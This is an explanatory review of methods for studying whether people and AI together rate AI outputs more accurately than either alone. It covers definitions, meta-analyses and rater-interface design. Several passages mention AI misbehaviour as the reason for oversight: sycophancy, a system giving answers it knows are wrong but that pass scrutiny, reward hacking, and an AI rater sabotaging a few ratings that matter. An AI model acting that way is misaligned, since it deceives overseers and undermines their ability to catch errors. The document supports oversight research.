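# Methods for studying human-AI complementarity in rating and oversight tasks

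## What is human-AI complementarity, and why study it in rating and oversight?

Human-AI complementarity occurs when people and an AI system together judge more accurately than either does alone. The term comes from human-computer interaction, which studies, among other things, how doctors and judges use a model's advice while keeping the final say. AI safety researchers have applied the idea to judging what AI systems write and do. Developers rely heavily on those judgements, and on a growing number of tasks AI already judges more accurately than people do.

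### Who rates AI outputs, and for what

In this literature, a rater is a person who makes judgements about AI outputs, such as whether a sentence is accurate, which of two answers is more helpful, or whether an AI agent's log contains sabotage. Many raters are crowd workers recruited through platforms such as Prolific. An AI rater is a model that makes the same kind of judgement. Researchers score both human and AI raters by comparing their ratings with a reference label (some papers call it a golden label), which is the answer that counts as correct. This label usually comes from slower, more careful human work.

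Developers use the ratings for training, evaluation and monitoring. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, adjusts a model towards the outputs that raters prefer, so the model can also learn the raters' consistent mistakes. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), describes the usual worry that training will reward answers that merely look good if raters cannot tell them from good ones. The result may be misleading information or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In evaluation, ratings help developers estimate how often a model invents facts or gives unsafe advice. In monitoring, people or other models check what a system is doing after release.

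In a fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, an AI rater was more accurate than human crowd workers. The researchers took 1,918 sentences from responses by Gemini, Google's chatbot, and asked 475 crowd workers to research them online and rate their accuracy. Individual ratings matched the reference label 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among several raters matched it 80.6% of the time. An AI rater with a search engine reached 87.7%. The crowd workers had no special training in fact-checking, so these figures don't measure how well professionals could do, but large rating projects often rely on similar workers.

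The gap is likely to widen. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, also from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume for planning purposes that supervision gets harder as the system's abilities increasingly exceed the overseer's, and harder again at machine speed and scale. They define misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent, and give the example of a system that confidently gives answers it knows are wrong but that pass human scrutiny. More effort from the same raters would not catch such answers. This is why researchers are interested in amplified oversight, which means using AI to help people supervise AI whose outputs they could not judge well unaided. Many researchers call this "scalable oversight", but Jain and colleagues avoid that phrase because it can also mean checking a very large number of outputs.

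### Rater assistance and hybridization

In rater assistance, the AI gives a rater material such as search results, a critique of the output or a suggested answer, and the rater then makes the judgement. In hybridization, the person and the AI rate separately and a rule combines their ratings. One common rule is routing, which sends each item either to a person or to the AI, usually based on the AI's confidence. People typically rate the items on which the AI is unsure.

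A rater who sees the AI's answer may follow it more than its accuracy warrants (over-reliance) or less (under-reliance). Routing avoids both problems because the person never sees the AI's answer, but it needs confidence scores that reflect the AI's accuracy. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. For example, of all the answers that a well-calibrated rater gives at 70% confidence, 70% are right. If an AI's confidence scores are as high for its errors as for its correct answers, the router can't use them to decide which items to send to a person. Researchers can also combine the two approaches by giving AI help to the people who handle the routed items.

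### The definition, and a weaker cousin

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, state the definition formally. Take a set of items with reference labels and compute a loss, a number that grows with error, for the human alone, for the AI alone and for the team. The team achieves complementarity on those items if

team loss < min(human loss, AI loss).

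For right-or-wrong ratings, the simplest loss is the share of ratings that are wrong. The inequality then means that the team is more accurate than either the human or the AI alone. A developer who fears missed sabotage more than false alarms can give misses a larger weight, which may change whether the same ratings satisfy the inequality. Several papers use the word "synergy" for complementarity.

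Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, split the inequality into two conditions, that the team beats the AI and that the team beats the human. Augmentation requires only the second, that the human does better with AI help than without it. When the AI is strong, augmentation is easy to achieve and is weak evidence that the person contributed anything. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, collected earlier experiments on AI explanations in which the team beat the human but not the AI. In one, people trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with AI help, while the AI alone scored 87.0%. In another, on predicting people's income category, the human scored 65%, the team 73% and the AI 75%.

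That pattern is common. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reports that, on average across 106 experiments, human-AI combinations did better than humans alone but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone.

### A worked example

Suppose a person and an AI each rate the same 1,000 items as accurate or inaccurate, without seeing each other's answers. The numbers below are invented.

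| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human right | 680 | 70 | 750 |
| Human wrong | 170 | 80 | 250 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The AI scores 85% and the human 75%. The ceiling is the score of a perfect chooser, who would take the right answer whenever at least one of them had it, and it is 680 + 170 + 70 = 920, or 92%. The seven points between the AI's score and the ceiling come from the 70 items that only the human got right.

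With two possible answers, the human and the AI disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, which happens on 240 items here. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) give team accuracy as the share of items both get right, plus the share on which they disagree multiplied by q, the fraction of disagreements the team resolves correctly. Here that is 0.68 + 0.24q.

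If the chooser tosses a coin, q is one half and the team's accuracy is 80%, the average of the two raters' accuracies. The team beats the human alone when q exceeds 70/240, about 29%. It beats the AI alone only when q exceeds 170/240, about 71%, because always siding with the AI gets 170 of the 240 disagreements right. Between 29% and 71%, the team shows augmentation without complementarity. For example, a chooser who is right on 60% of the disagreements does better than chance, but the team's accuracy is then 82.4%, which is lower than the AI's alone.

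Campagner and colleagues prove an equivalent condition that is easier to use when a person makes the final decision. If the AI is more accurate than the person, and the person never changes an answer they both agree on, the team beats the AI if and only if the person's overrides are right more often than wrong. Suppose the person overrides the AI on 50 of the 70 disagreements where it is wrong and on 20 of the 170 where it is right. The team gains 50 correct answers, loses 20 and ends at 88%. A person who corrects the AI on all 70 but also rejects 70 of its correct answers ends at 85%, the same as the AI alone. In this example, over-reliance means accepting the AI's answer on any of the 70, and under-reliance means rejecting it on any of the 170.

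The ceiling depends on how far the two raters' errors overlap. If the errors in the example were independent, both raters would be wrong on 0.25 × 0.15 = 3.75% of items, and the ceiling would be 96.25%. In the table, both are wrong on 8% of items, which is a correlation of about 0.27 by the formula Guo and colleagues use for joint errors. At maximum overlap, the human is wrong on every item the AI gets wrong. The ceiling is then 85%, and no interface or routing rule that chooses between the two answers can improve on the AI.

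### What the four cells look like in real data

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks much closer to oversight than those in the medical and prediction studies. It compared more than 420 crowd workers with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 1,886 questions about knowledge, factuality, long documents and detecting deception. On the items used for the final test, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the majority vote of the human raters 49.9%. The people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items. If these figures all describe the same items, perfect choices between the two answers would have reached about 78% accuracy. Just matching the AI alone would have required choosing correctly in roughly three of four cases where only one side was right. Routing items by confidence gained 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone,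 too little for a study of that size to distinguish from chance. The raters were not experts, though some questions were written for experts, so expert raters might add more. But stronger models than GPT-5-mini are now in use, and they may leave fewer items that only people get right.

Clinical data show that a team can do worse than the AI alone even when the clinicians are right in many of the cases the AI gets wrong. Campagner and colleagues reanalysed seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then decided. In a study of knee scans, 12 radiologists were right 76% of the time alone, the (simulated) AI 80%, and the radiologists' final decisions 77%. The published counts imply a ceiling of about 95%, which the team would reach if the final decision were right whenever the radiologist or the AI was. The radiologists overrode the AI correctly 202 times and wrongly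 238 times, so they narrowly failed the condition above that correct overrides outnumber wrong ones.

Campagner and colleagues attribute such failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI gradually makes the human less willing to correct it. The counts from the knee study fit that account poorly. When the radiologists and the AI disagreed, the radiologists kept their own answer in 440 of 507 cases and gave up a correct diagnosis only 21 times. They lost accuracy by keeping wrong diagnoses, and the same was true in the other three studies where the team did worse than the AI. In all three studies that achieved complementarity, the clinicians were slightly better than the AI to begin with, whereas raters of AI outputs increasingly start out worse than the AI.

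One of those three, on spinal X-rays, also shows that the ceiling is not an absolute limit. The ceiling assumes that the final answer in each case is one of the two original ones, but people who look again can change their minds, for better or worse. When the orthopaedists and the AI had both been wrong, the final diagnosis was still right in 10 of 14 cases, and when both had been right, it was wrong in 16 of 177. The ceiling is strict for hybridization, where a rule picks between two finished ratings. With rater assistance, it is a useful reference point that a team may occasionally exceed.

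### What the definition leaves out

Ferrario and colleagues criticize the use of complementarity as a gold standard, and some of their objections apply directly to rating. Because the definition is relative, two poor raters who make different mistakes can achieve complementarity and still perform poorly together. A good average can also hide a group of items on which the team does worse than the AI. The definition also ignores the size of the gain and the resources needed to achieve it. In the invented example, a team that gets 851 items right achieves complementarity, but the one extra correct answer required 1,000 human ratings.

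Nobody can observe complementarity while the work is going on, either, because computing it requires reference labels. A developer may know from a past study that a procedure worked, but has to hope it still works on new items with a new model. Jain and colleagues expect the labels themselves to become a problem as AI raters get good enough that researchers can no longer tell their ratings from those of experts.

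### Why keep people when the AI rates better?

An obvious objection to studying complementarity is that if the AI is the better rater, it should do the rating alone. Bansal and colleagues raise this objection to earlier studies of explanations, in which every human-AI team would have done better without the human. Jain and colleagues accept that the objection has force, writing that if AI alone keeps beating human-AI teams, there is "little rationale for retaining humans in most decision-making loops".

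Jain and colleagues' first answer is that overall accuracy doesn't show where the errors fall. Of the 1,918 sentences in their fact-checking set, 280 had an AI confidence of 0.62 or lower. On those, the AI rater was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. This may slightly overstate people's advantage, because the cut-off was chosen on the same sentences used to report the result. It is safer to choose the cut-off on one part of the data and test it on held-out items, which play no part in setting thresholds or choosing designs. Still, people were about eleven points more accurate on a group of sentences that can be identified by AI confidence, and "use the better rater" overlooks that advantage.

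Combining human and AI raters may also protect against reward hacking, in which a model in training learns to exploit the weaknesses of whatever scores it. Xu and colleagues add that an AI overseer may share blind spots with the system it oversees, which is plausible when both learned from similar data. If the human and the AI make different kinds of errors, a mixed team should be harder to exploit than either member alone. This argument is plausible, but neither paper tests it by training a model against mixed teams and single raters.

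In the argument from human values, Jain and colleagues hold that people are by definition more accurate than any AI about whether an output is what people want, and that somebody has to keep asking them because values change. A commenter on the blog post in which Bridgers, Jain and colleagues presented the research objected that this works only for easy questions. People answer differently in different contexts, and sometimes disagree with their own earlier answer when they reflect on it. A sufficiently capable AI might also predict what people would say in situations they have never faced. This is a good objection to treating any particular rating as correct because a human gave it, but it doesn't refute the weaker claim that people are the source of information about what people value. That claim mostly concerns where reference labels come from, and gives no reason to expect that a crowd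 worker will predict those labels better than an AI rater.

The remaining argument for human raters is about trust. An AI rater might be capable of sabotaging the ratings, and Jain and colleagues point out that societies have long experience of guarding against untrustworthy people in important roles but very little of guarding against untrustworthy models. A high test-set score is weak reassurance against sabotage, because a model could rate honestly on almost every item and dishonestly on the few that matter. A human check could therefore be worthwhile even if it didn't improve average accuracy. But a rater who approves whatever the AI suggests offers no protection, so this argument also depends on human raters relying on the AI appropriately.

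Even if AI raters replaced human ones, people would still have to supply the judgements that train and test the AI rater, or write the rules it applies. Jain and colleagues expect complementarity to matter for those tasks too. For the ordinary rating of outputs, the case for replacing people depends on measuring how many items only the person gets right and whether those items can be found at a reasonable cost.

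## How often do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

In published experiments, people and AI together beat the better of the two fairly often, but on average they do worse. The main evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. The average reported in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* comes from the same experiments.

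### How the meta-analysis worked

An experiment qualified if people and an AI worked together on a task and the paper gave a numerical score for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper also had to be peer-reviewed, in English, and detailed enough to show how many people took part and how much their scores varied. A search of three databases returned 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified, with 106 experiments between them. Many experiments tested several kinds of AI help or scored performance in several ways, so they yielded 370 comparisons, or effect sizes.

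Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured error, speed or quality. To put them on one scale, the researchers used Hedges' g:

g = J × (team mean − baseline mean) / s

Here s is the standard deviation of participants' scores, and J is a correction factor slightly below 1 that matters only in small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If participants' accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means the team scores about 2.3 points below the baseline. The same g means a larger gap in accuracy when participants' accuracies vary more.

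Effect sizes from one experiment often share a control group, so the 370 effect sizes contain less information than 370 from separate experiments would. The researchers therefore used a three-level model, which separates sampling error, differences between effect sizes within an experiment, and differences between experiments.

### The overall result

The average human-AI team did worse than the better of the human and the AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but better than the human alone (g = +0.64). The typical experiment therefore found augmentation without complementarity. The +0.64 may be too high, because the researchers found signs of publication bias in favour of studies where AI helped people. They found no such signs for complementarity.

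Despite the negative average, the team did better than the better party in 140 (44%) of the 315 effect sizes for decision tasks scored by accuracy. Some of those wins will be luck, but luck doesn't explain most of the spread. I-squared, the share of variation that sampling error doesn't explain, was 97.7%. The model's estimate of the variance of the true effects is 1.19, a standard deviation of about 1.1. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, 95% of them lie between roughly −2.4 and +1.9 and about 42% are above zero, so a developer can infer very little about any particular task from the average alone.

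To explain the spread, Vaccaro and colleagues compared groups of experiments. These are some of their results, all in Hedges' g:

| Group | Effect sizes | Team against better party (95% interval) | Team against human | Team against AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | +0.74 | −0.53 |
| Human better alone | 121 | +0.46 (+0.28 to +0.65) | +0.40 | +2.20 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) | +0.65 | +0.22 |
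| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 (−0.09 to +0.48) | +0.52 | +1.07 |
| Yes-or-no answers | 132 | −0.53 (−0.76 to −0.31) | +0.56 | −0.17 |
| AI explanation shown | 142 | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) | +0.62 | +0.28 |
| No explanation | 228 | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) | +0.65 | +0.31 |
| AI confidence shown | 101 | −0.12 (−0.31 to +0.07) | +0.59 | +0.37 |
| No confidence shown | 269 | −0.29 (−0.50 to −0.08) | +0.66 | +0.26 |

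### Who is better alone

The largest difference is between experiments where the human was better alone and experiments where the AI was. Part of this difference follows from the definitions, because when the human is better, beating the better party means beating the human, so complementarity and augmentation are the same. AI help improved people's performance in both groups. It helped more when the AI was stronger, but people in those experiments started so far behind that it closed only a little over half of their gap with the AI.

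Relative to the better of the human or the AI alone, teams did better on creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, than on decision tasks, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.006). The average gain on creation tasks was not itself statistically significant, as there were only 34 effect sizes. The last two columns suggest that relative skill explains some of the difference between task types too. Teams beat the AI by far more on creation tasks than on decision tasks, but beat the human by a similar amount on both, so the AI was probably the weaker party more often on creation tasks.

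Explanations and displayed confidence made no significant difference, and the researchers suggest that the field give them less attention. That goes a bit far, because the comparison is between experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, and it groups good explanations with bad ones. The result is fair evidence that adding an explanation doesn't reliably produce complementarity, but weak evidence about any particular kind of help.

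### Hotel reviews and birds

The researchers illustrate the role of relative skill with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Each worker labelled 30 items, either alone or with an AI's suggestions. Some workers who got suggestions also saw a note on how accurate the AI was for that type of item.

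| Task | AI alone | Human alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Bird images | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Malone's explanation, in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, is that people who do a task better than the AI are probably also better at knowing when to trust it. The figures fit this if we assume that the workers' errors and the AI's were independent, and that nobody changed an answer on which both agreed. Under those assumptions, when only the worker or only the AI was right about a hotel review, the worker's final answer was right about 60% of the time, and workers needed 69% to match the AI's overall accuracy. For birds, the figure was 86%, and workers needed 61% to match their own unaided accuracy. Even so, the workers gained more from the AI on hotel reviews (14 points) than on birds (9 points). They still fell short of the AI on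 hotel reviews because it had started 18 points ahead.

The experiment was small, with 25 workers in each condition, and its items were unusual because Cabrera and colleagues took ten of the 30 from groups on which the AI did badly. They told the workers that the AI was 90% accurate. If it was about that accurate on an ordinary mix of images, the workers on the bird task might have been less accurate than the AI on such a mix, and complementarity would have been much harder to reach.

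### Does this carry over to rating AI outputs?

Rating AI outputs is on the unfavourable side of most of these comparisons. It is a decision task, even when raters score on a scale, because the meta-analysis counted giving a number as a decision. Raters often answer yes or no. The AI is also often the better rater. Crowd workers trailed it by 7 points in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, even after a majority vote, and by 19 points on the questions used by Xu and colleagues. The average of −0.54 is therefore a reasonable starting guess for a rater who sees the AI's answer and then decides. The −0.53 average for yes-or-no answers isn't a reason to lower that guess, because many of the same experiments contribute to both averages.

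It is only a starting guess, because the true effects also vary widely among experiments where the AI was better alone. The same normal approximation puts about a third of them above zero. The meta-analysis also used the average score of individual participants as its human baseline, whereas rating projects often combine several raters, which can narrow or remove the AI's lead.

The guess is least useful for hybridization. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is rater assistance. Only three experiments, with four effect sizes, split the task between human and AI in advance. The average effect was +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to +0.87, so the true effect could easily be zero or negative.

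In two experiments, people and AI together were more accurate than the AI alone, which was more accurate than people alone. Hemmer and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier that also predicted how well a person would do on each image, and it sent people the images on which it predicted they would do better. This routing reached 84% accuracy, against 67% for people and 75% for the AI. Lee and colleagues (2021) had physical therapists give an AI feedback on the features of a patient's case before the AI made the assessment. Accuracy was 93%, against 75% for the therapists and 87% for the AI. In a writing task, however, Lai and colleagues (2022) found that people who edited AI summaries produced worse summaries than people who wrote unaided. The two successes show that complementarity is possible even when the AI is stronger, but they don't establish that splitting the task works.

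Another objection, from a referee in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, was that average performance barely reflects the rare but serious errors that are the reason people supervise AI in high-stakes work. Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the point and suggested weighting each error by its seriousness. Most of the pooled experiments didn't do this, so they would have recorded a loss for a reviewer who caught a rare case of sabotage but slightly lowered overall accuracy.

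### Has newer AI changed the picture?

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions that the pooled experiments predate frontier language models and mostly involve systems that sort items into categories, so the averages may not describe work with current systems. There was some sign of progress within the period. The average effect of combining people and AI, relative to the better of the two, rose from −0.56 in 2020 and −0.47 in 2021 to +0.01 in 2022 and +0.11 in 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on amplified oversight, notes that the experiments from 2022–23 show no overall effect in either direction.

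Between 2020 and 2022, the team's lead over the human hardly changed, while its result against the AI went from −0.21 to +0.82. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may have got better at designing for complementarity, but their figures point to a less encouraging explanation, that the later experiments may have happened to use AI that was weaker relative to the participants.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) followed up their earlier work with an analysis of generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find peer-reviewed experiments, decide which qualified and extract the figures. The 420 papers included so far overlap very little with the earlier set, and the results are similar. Teams beat humans alone by 0.53 but trailed the better of the human or AI alone by 0.35 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52), or by 0.20 without the outliers. Better models have not removed the shortfall,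 perhaps because a better model also raises the score the team has to beat.

The estimate of −0.35 comes from only 54 of the 451 experiments, because the rest did not measure the AI alone. Heterogeneity is still very high (I-squared = 93.8%). AI agents did the review, which adds a risk of error, and humans checked only 30 papers per stage. A second AI, from a different developer, agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the inclusion decisions, and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes for another 30 papers.

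*AutoAnalysis* also found more complementarity in experiments where the human and the AI handled different parts of the work (p = 0.031). This agrees with the few earlier cases, but Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting for multiple comparisons, and they treat the result as a hypothesis for new experiments. Unlike in 2024, explanations were associated with larger gains over the human alone. Crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did, so rating projects that rely on them may benefit less from it.

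### An inventory experiment that found complementarity

In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) report a gain of about 10% over the better baseline. In their classroom experiment, 69 participants played a game based on real sales data, trying to keep a fashion product in stock without being left with too much of it. The score was profit as a share of the revenue from meeting all demand with nothing left over.

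The "human alone" baseline was a person who saw the recommendation of a standard ordering algorithm, and it scored 0.466. The "AI alone" baseline was a language model that saw the same recommendation, and it scored 0.482 over 100 runs of each game. People who saw the algorithm's recommendation, the model's recommendation and the model's reasoning scored 0.534. This is 10.2% higher than 0.484, the average of the better baseline in each of the three games.

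Nobody played without help, so the experiment measures what a language model adds to a person who already has an algorithm. This probably doesn't undermine the result, because an unaided person would likely score lower, but a stronger language model could undermine it by raising the AI's score.

An average like this can also mislead because it combines different players. If weak players copy the AI and strong players ignore it, the team average can beat both baselines even though no individual beats the better of their own unaided score and the AI's. Baek and colleagues tested for this and found a clear average benefit to individuals in one of three games. They also estimate that at least 30% to 60% of players benefited, depending on the game. They base that estimate on the largest gap between two score distributions, each with about 20 people. With so few people, the largest gap tends to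 be well above zero by chance, so the lower figures in particular may be too high.

The result fits the meta-analysis better than it first appears to, because people and the model were almost equally good. People improved on the model mainly by noticing things it had missed, such as orders that would never arrive. Raters who are 19 points behind the AI are in a much worse position to improve on it.

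In a fourth arrangement, which may be the most relevant to oversight, the model placed the orders and the person could give it written guidance every four periods. This arrangement scored 0.464, slightly below the model on its own. Baek and colleagues caution that better ways of giving guidance, or stronger models, could change this result. With the tools they tested, people added value when they made each decision themselves, but the experiment detected no added value when they only gave the model periodic guidance.

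## Which methods help design a rater's task and screen?

Raters' accuracy depends partly on what they see on the screen and how researchers word the question. Human-computer interaction (HCI) offers methods for designing both, while psychometrics and survey research offer ways to judge how far to trust the answers.

### From watching raters to comparing screens

Designers usually begin with task analysis, which means breaking a job into steps and working out where people go wrong. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) did this for a standard task in which a rater reads a conversation and picks the more helpful of two AI answers. The rater has to understand the conversation, read both answers, find the parts that correspond, judge each difference and weigh the differences. When the answers are long, raters forget details and have to keep looking back. The researchers therefore built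 an interface, also called DxHF, that makes reading and comparing easier but still has the rater pick the more helpful answer.

Watching raters can reveal problems that a designer wouldn't think of. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), researchers sat in while annotators discussed their disagreements, noted why each person had chosen each label, and used the notes to draft changes to the labels. This is close to co-design, in which a tool's future users help design it. Co-design is most useful when raters know something the designers don't. The changes need to stop before the main data collection because ratings made under different labels are hard to compare.

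Once designers have a prototype, they can run think-aloud sessions, in which people say what they are thinking as they try it. Survey researchers call a similar pretest a cognitive interview. *Analyzing Privacy Policies Using Contextual Integrity Annotations* (2018) collected seven narrated sessions and used them to rewrite confusing instructions before giving the task to crowd workers. Seven sessions are enough to find a confusing instruction, but not to measure how often it misleads people or to tell whether the new wording makes ratings more accurate.

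If the design includes an AI assistant that doesn't exist yet, researchers can play its part, which is called the Wizard of Oz method. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), crowd workers extracted emissions figures from company reports with the help of "AI" suggestions that the researchers had manipulated by hand. The method lets researchers decide exactly which suggestions are wrong.

Shi and colleagues also simulated the raters. A language model gave each answer a helpfulness score s, and the simulated rater preferred answer A with probability

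P(A) = exp(β s(A)) / (exp(β s(A)) + exp(β s(B))).

A simulated rater with β = 0 chooses at random, and as β grows it picks the higher-scoring answer more reliably. On 50 comparisons, splitting the answers into short claims improved accuracy for all erratic raters (β below 2), and the benefit levelled off above β = 3. Simulation can rule out bad designs with little effort, but these simulated raters gave every claim equal weight, whereas people skim.

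To find out which screen produces better ratings, researchers need a controlled comparison in which people rate the same items on different screens. Logs and comments then help explain the result. In the DxHF study, the logs showed that raters took 18 seconds longer per comparison with the new interface. Some raters commented that it helped with complicated questions but distracted them on simple ones, which is a reason to make the extra display optional. Designers can also vary the task from person to person. *SurveyMan* (2014) describes a tool that randomizes the survey separately for each respondent, so that researchers can detect effects of question order, wording and fatigue.

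### Whole answers or single claims

DxHF is an interface for comparing two answers to a question. It uses GPT-4 to split both answers into claims, fades the claims that seem irrelevant to the question and links similar claims across the answers. Shi and colleagues had 160 Prolific workers make five comparisons with DxHF and five with plain text. The workers' choices matched the reference label 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% with plain text (p = 0.03). When the researchers excluded raters who said they were fully certain, the gain was 6.4 percentage points.

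The study used only ten comparisons, so the gain might not carry over to other items. The reference labels were the preferences of earlier crowd workers, so a higher score means closer agreement with those workers, who may have been wrong. Shi and colleagues add that the design doesn't suit judgements of tone, style or coherence, which depend on the text as a whole.

Smaller units also make raters more consistent. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) studied 120 long summaries that experts had checked for faithfulness to the source. The experts either scored the whole summary or marked each clause as faithful or not, in which case the summary's score was the share of faithful clauses. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between raters averaged 14.0 when they scored whole summaries and 7.8 when they marked clauses.

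The largest difference (18.5 against 6.8) was for story summaries, where the researchers reused whole-summary scores that an earlier study had collected from other raters. They collected both kinds of rating themselves for biomedical summaries, where the figures were 11.8 and 7.3, or 11.7 and 9.3 when the summaries copied less from the source. Some of the reduction is arithmetic, because an average of many small judgements varies less than one large judgement.

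Rating clauses takes more work, but experts may not need to rate all of them. Scores based on a random half of the clauses ranked the summaries in almost the same order as scores based on all of them (a rank correlation of 0.89), though raters then varied more. Rating a random half would work poorly for finding sabotage, because the sabotage might be in the other half. Krishna and colleagues also averaged the clause ratings with equal weight, so one dangerous line would barely change the score of a long answer.

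### Scores or comparisons

A rater can score each answer on a scale or choose the better of two. A developer who wants to know whether an answer is good enough needs scores, but people use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), individual experts' average scores for aesthetic quality ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and the share of their scores at the two extremes ranged from 10% to 81%. In a comparison, a harsh rater is equally harsh on both options. The experts' rankings correlated more strongly with the group's when they made comparisons (0.78 to 0.92) than when they gave scores (0.71 to 0.87).

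Separate scores also hide small differences. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports on Community Notes, where X users write and rate notes that add context to posts. When the same person rated both an AI-written and a human-written note on one post, the two ratings were equal in 71.0% of 21,978 cases.

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people score AI answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, compare them in pairs, to test whether the two formats lead to the same conclusion. Across 500 pairs, the formats gave the same result only 40.6% of the time.

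The two formats produced opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs. In another 45%, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. Raters who use the same format also disagree a lot. The researchers gave half credit when only one of two labels was a tie. By that measure, one rater agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, and agreement between the two formats was 63%. Ordinary disagreement between raters could therefore explain much of the inconsistency between formats.

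Whether raters score answers or compare them may affect which model looks best. The researchers trained one system for selecting answers on AI-made scores and another on AI-made comparisons. When people judged the results by comparison, the system trained on comparisons improved on the original model by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on scores by 5.3. When people judged by scoring, the system trained on comparisons gained about 4 points and the one trained on scores about 5. Developers who train and test with the same format may therefore overestimate their progress.

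Comparisons are not always the better choice, even for people. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that qualified raters often contradicted themselves on hard items, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. For AI raters, *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that irrelevant features of an answer swayed comparisons more than scores. But in *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), changing only the design of the rating scale moved about 20% of AI-scored texts into a different category.

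A study that gives people and an AI the same format could favour one of them by accident. Running the AI rater again with the same prompt wouldn't reveal this. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) points out that repetition only tests whether the AI reproduces its own labels, so researchers have to change the design to find out whether the labels depend on it.

### Labels, layout and the option to abstain

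Survey researchers have long known that small changes in a question can change the answers, such as asking whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertising rather than "allow" it. They also know that people often satisfice, which means they choose an answer that seems good enough without considering all the options.

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) measured how a task's layout affects ratings. They randomly assigned 917 Prolific workers to five versions of a task in which people marked tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. All versions used the same 3,000 tweets and definitions. With all the options on one screen, workers marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech and 51.6% as offensive. When they went through all their tweets for hate speech and then again for offensive language, the figures were 33.5% and 54.4%. The reverse order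 gave 31.8% and 59.0%.

Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen is the most common layout in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks. It produced the fewest marks of both kinds, as we would expect if raters were satisficing. The study had no reference labels, so it could not establish which layout was most accurate. But if a developer measured the rate of hate speech in two models' outputs using a different layout for each, they could mistake an effect of the layout for a difference between the models.

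Designers also have to decide what raters should do when they don't know the answer. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) describes an early interface for comparing the behaviour of AI agents that had one key for a tie and another for "can't tell". The two annotators in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) could mark examples as "unfamiliar". Keeping these answers separate is useful because an unfamiliar item might need an expert, whereas a tie might need no further work.

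An option to abstain also lets raters avoid difficult judgments. The experts in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus, which suggests that some ties hid real differences. Abstentions can also distort the results of a complementarity study, because if researchers drop the items on which raters abstained, measured human accuracy rises without anyone judging better. Researchers could instead count each abstention as a guess, or pass the item to the AI and score the combined system on all items.

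### Instructions, training and checks

Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback*, apply practices from psychology experiments to rating AI summaries. They suggest four criteria (accuracy, coverage, condensation and fluency) and a six-point scale from "very bad" to "very good", with no midpoint because people overuse it. Raters would get feedback on deliberately tricky practice items and start the real task only after rating at least ten adequately, which could mean within one point of the experts' ratings. The real task would also include items with known ratings. These proposals are sensible, but Hagendorff and Fabi did not test them together.

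Training can also improve the instructions. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), nine full-time annotators did a pilot and wrote justifications for their ratings. The researchers used the justifications to find common mistakes and misunderstandings, revised the instructions and inspected another batch. The annotators also collected borderline cases. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) similarly describes pilot coding and calibration meetings, where reviewers agree on how to apply the criteria. This much preparation suits a small permanent team better than hundreds of crowd workers who each spend half an hour on a task.

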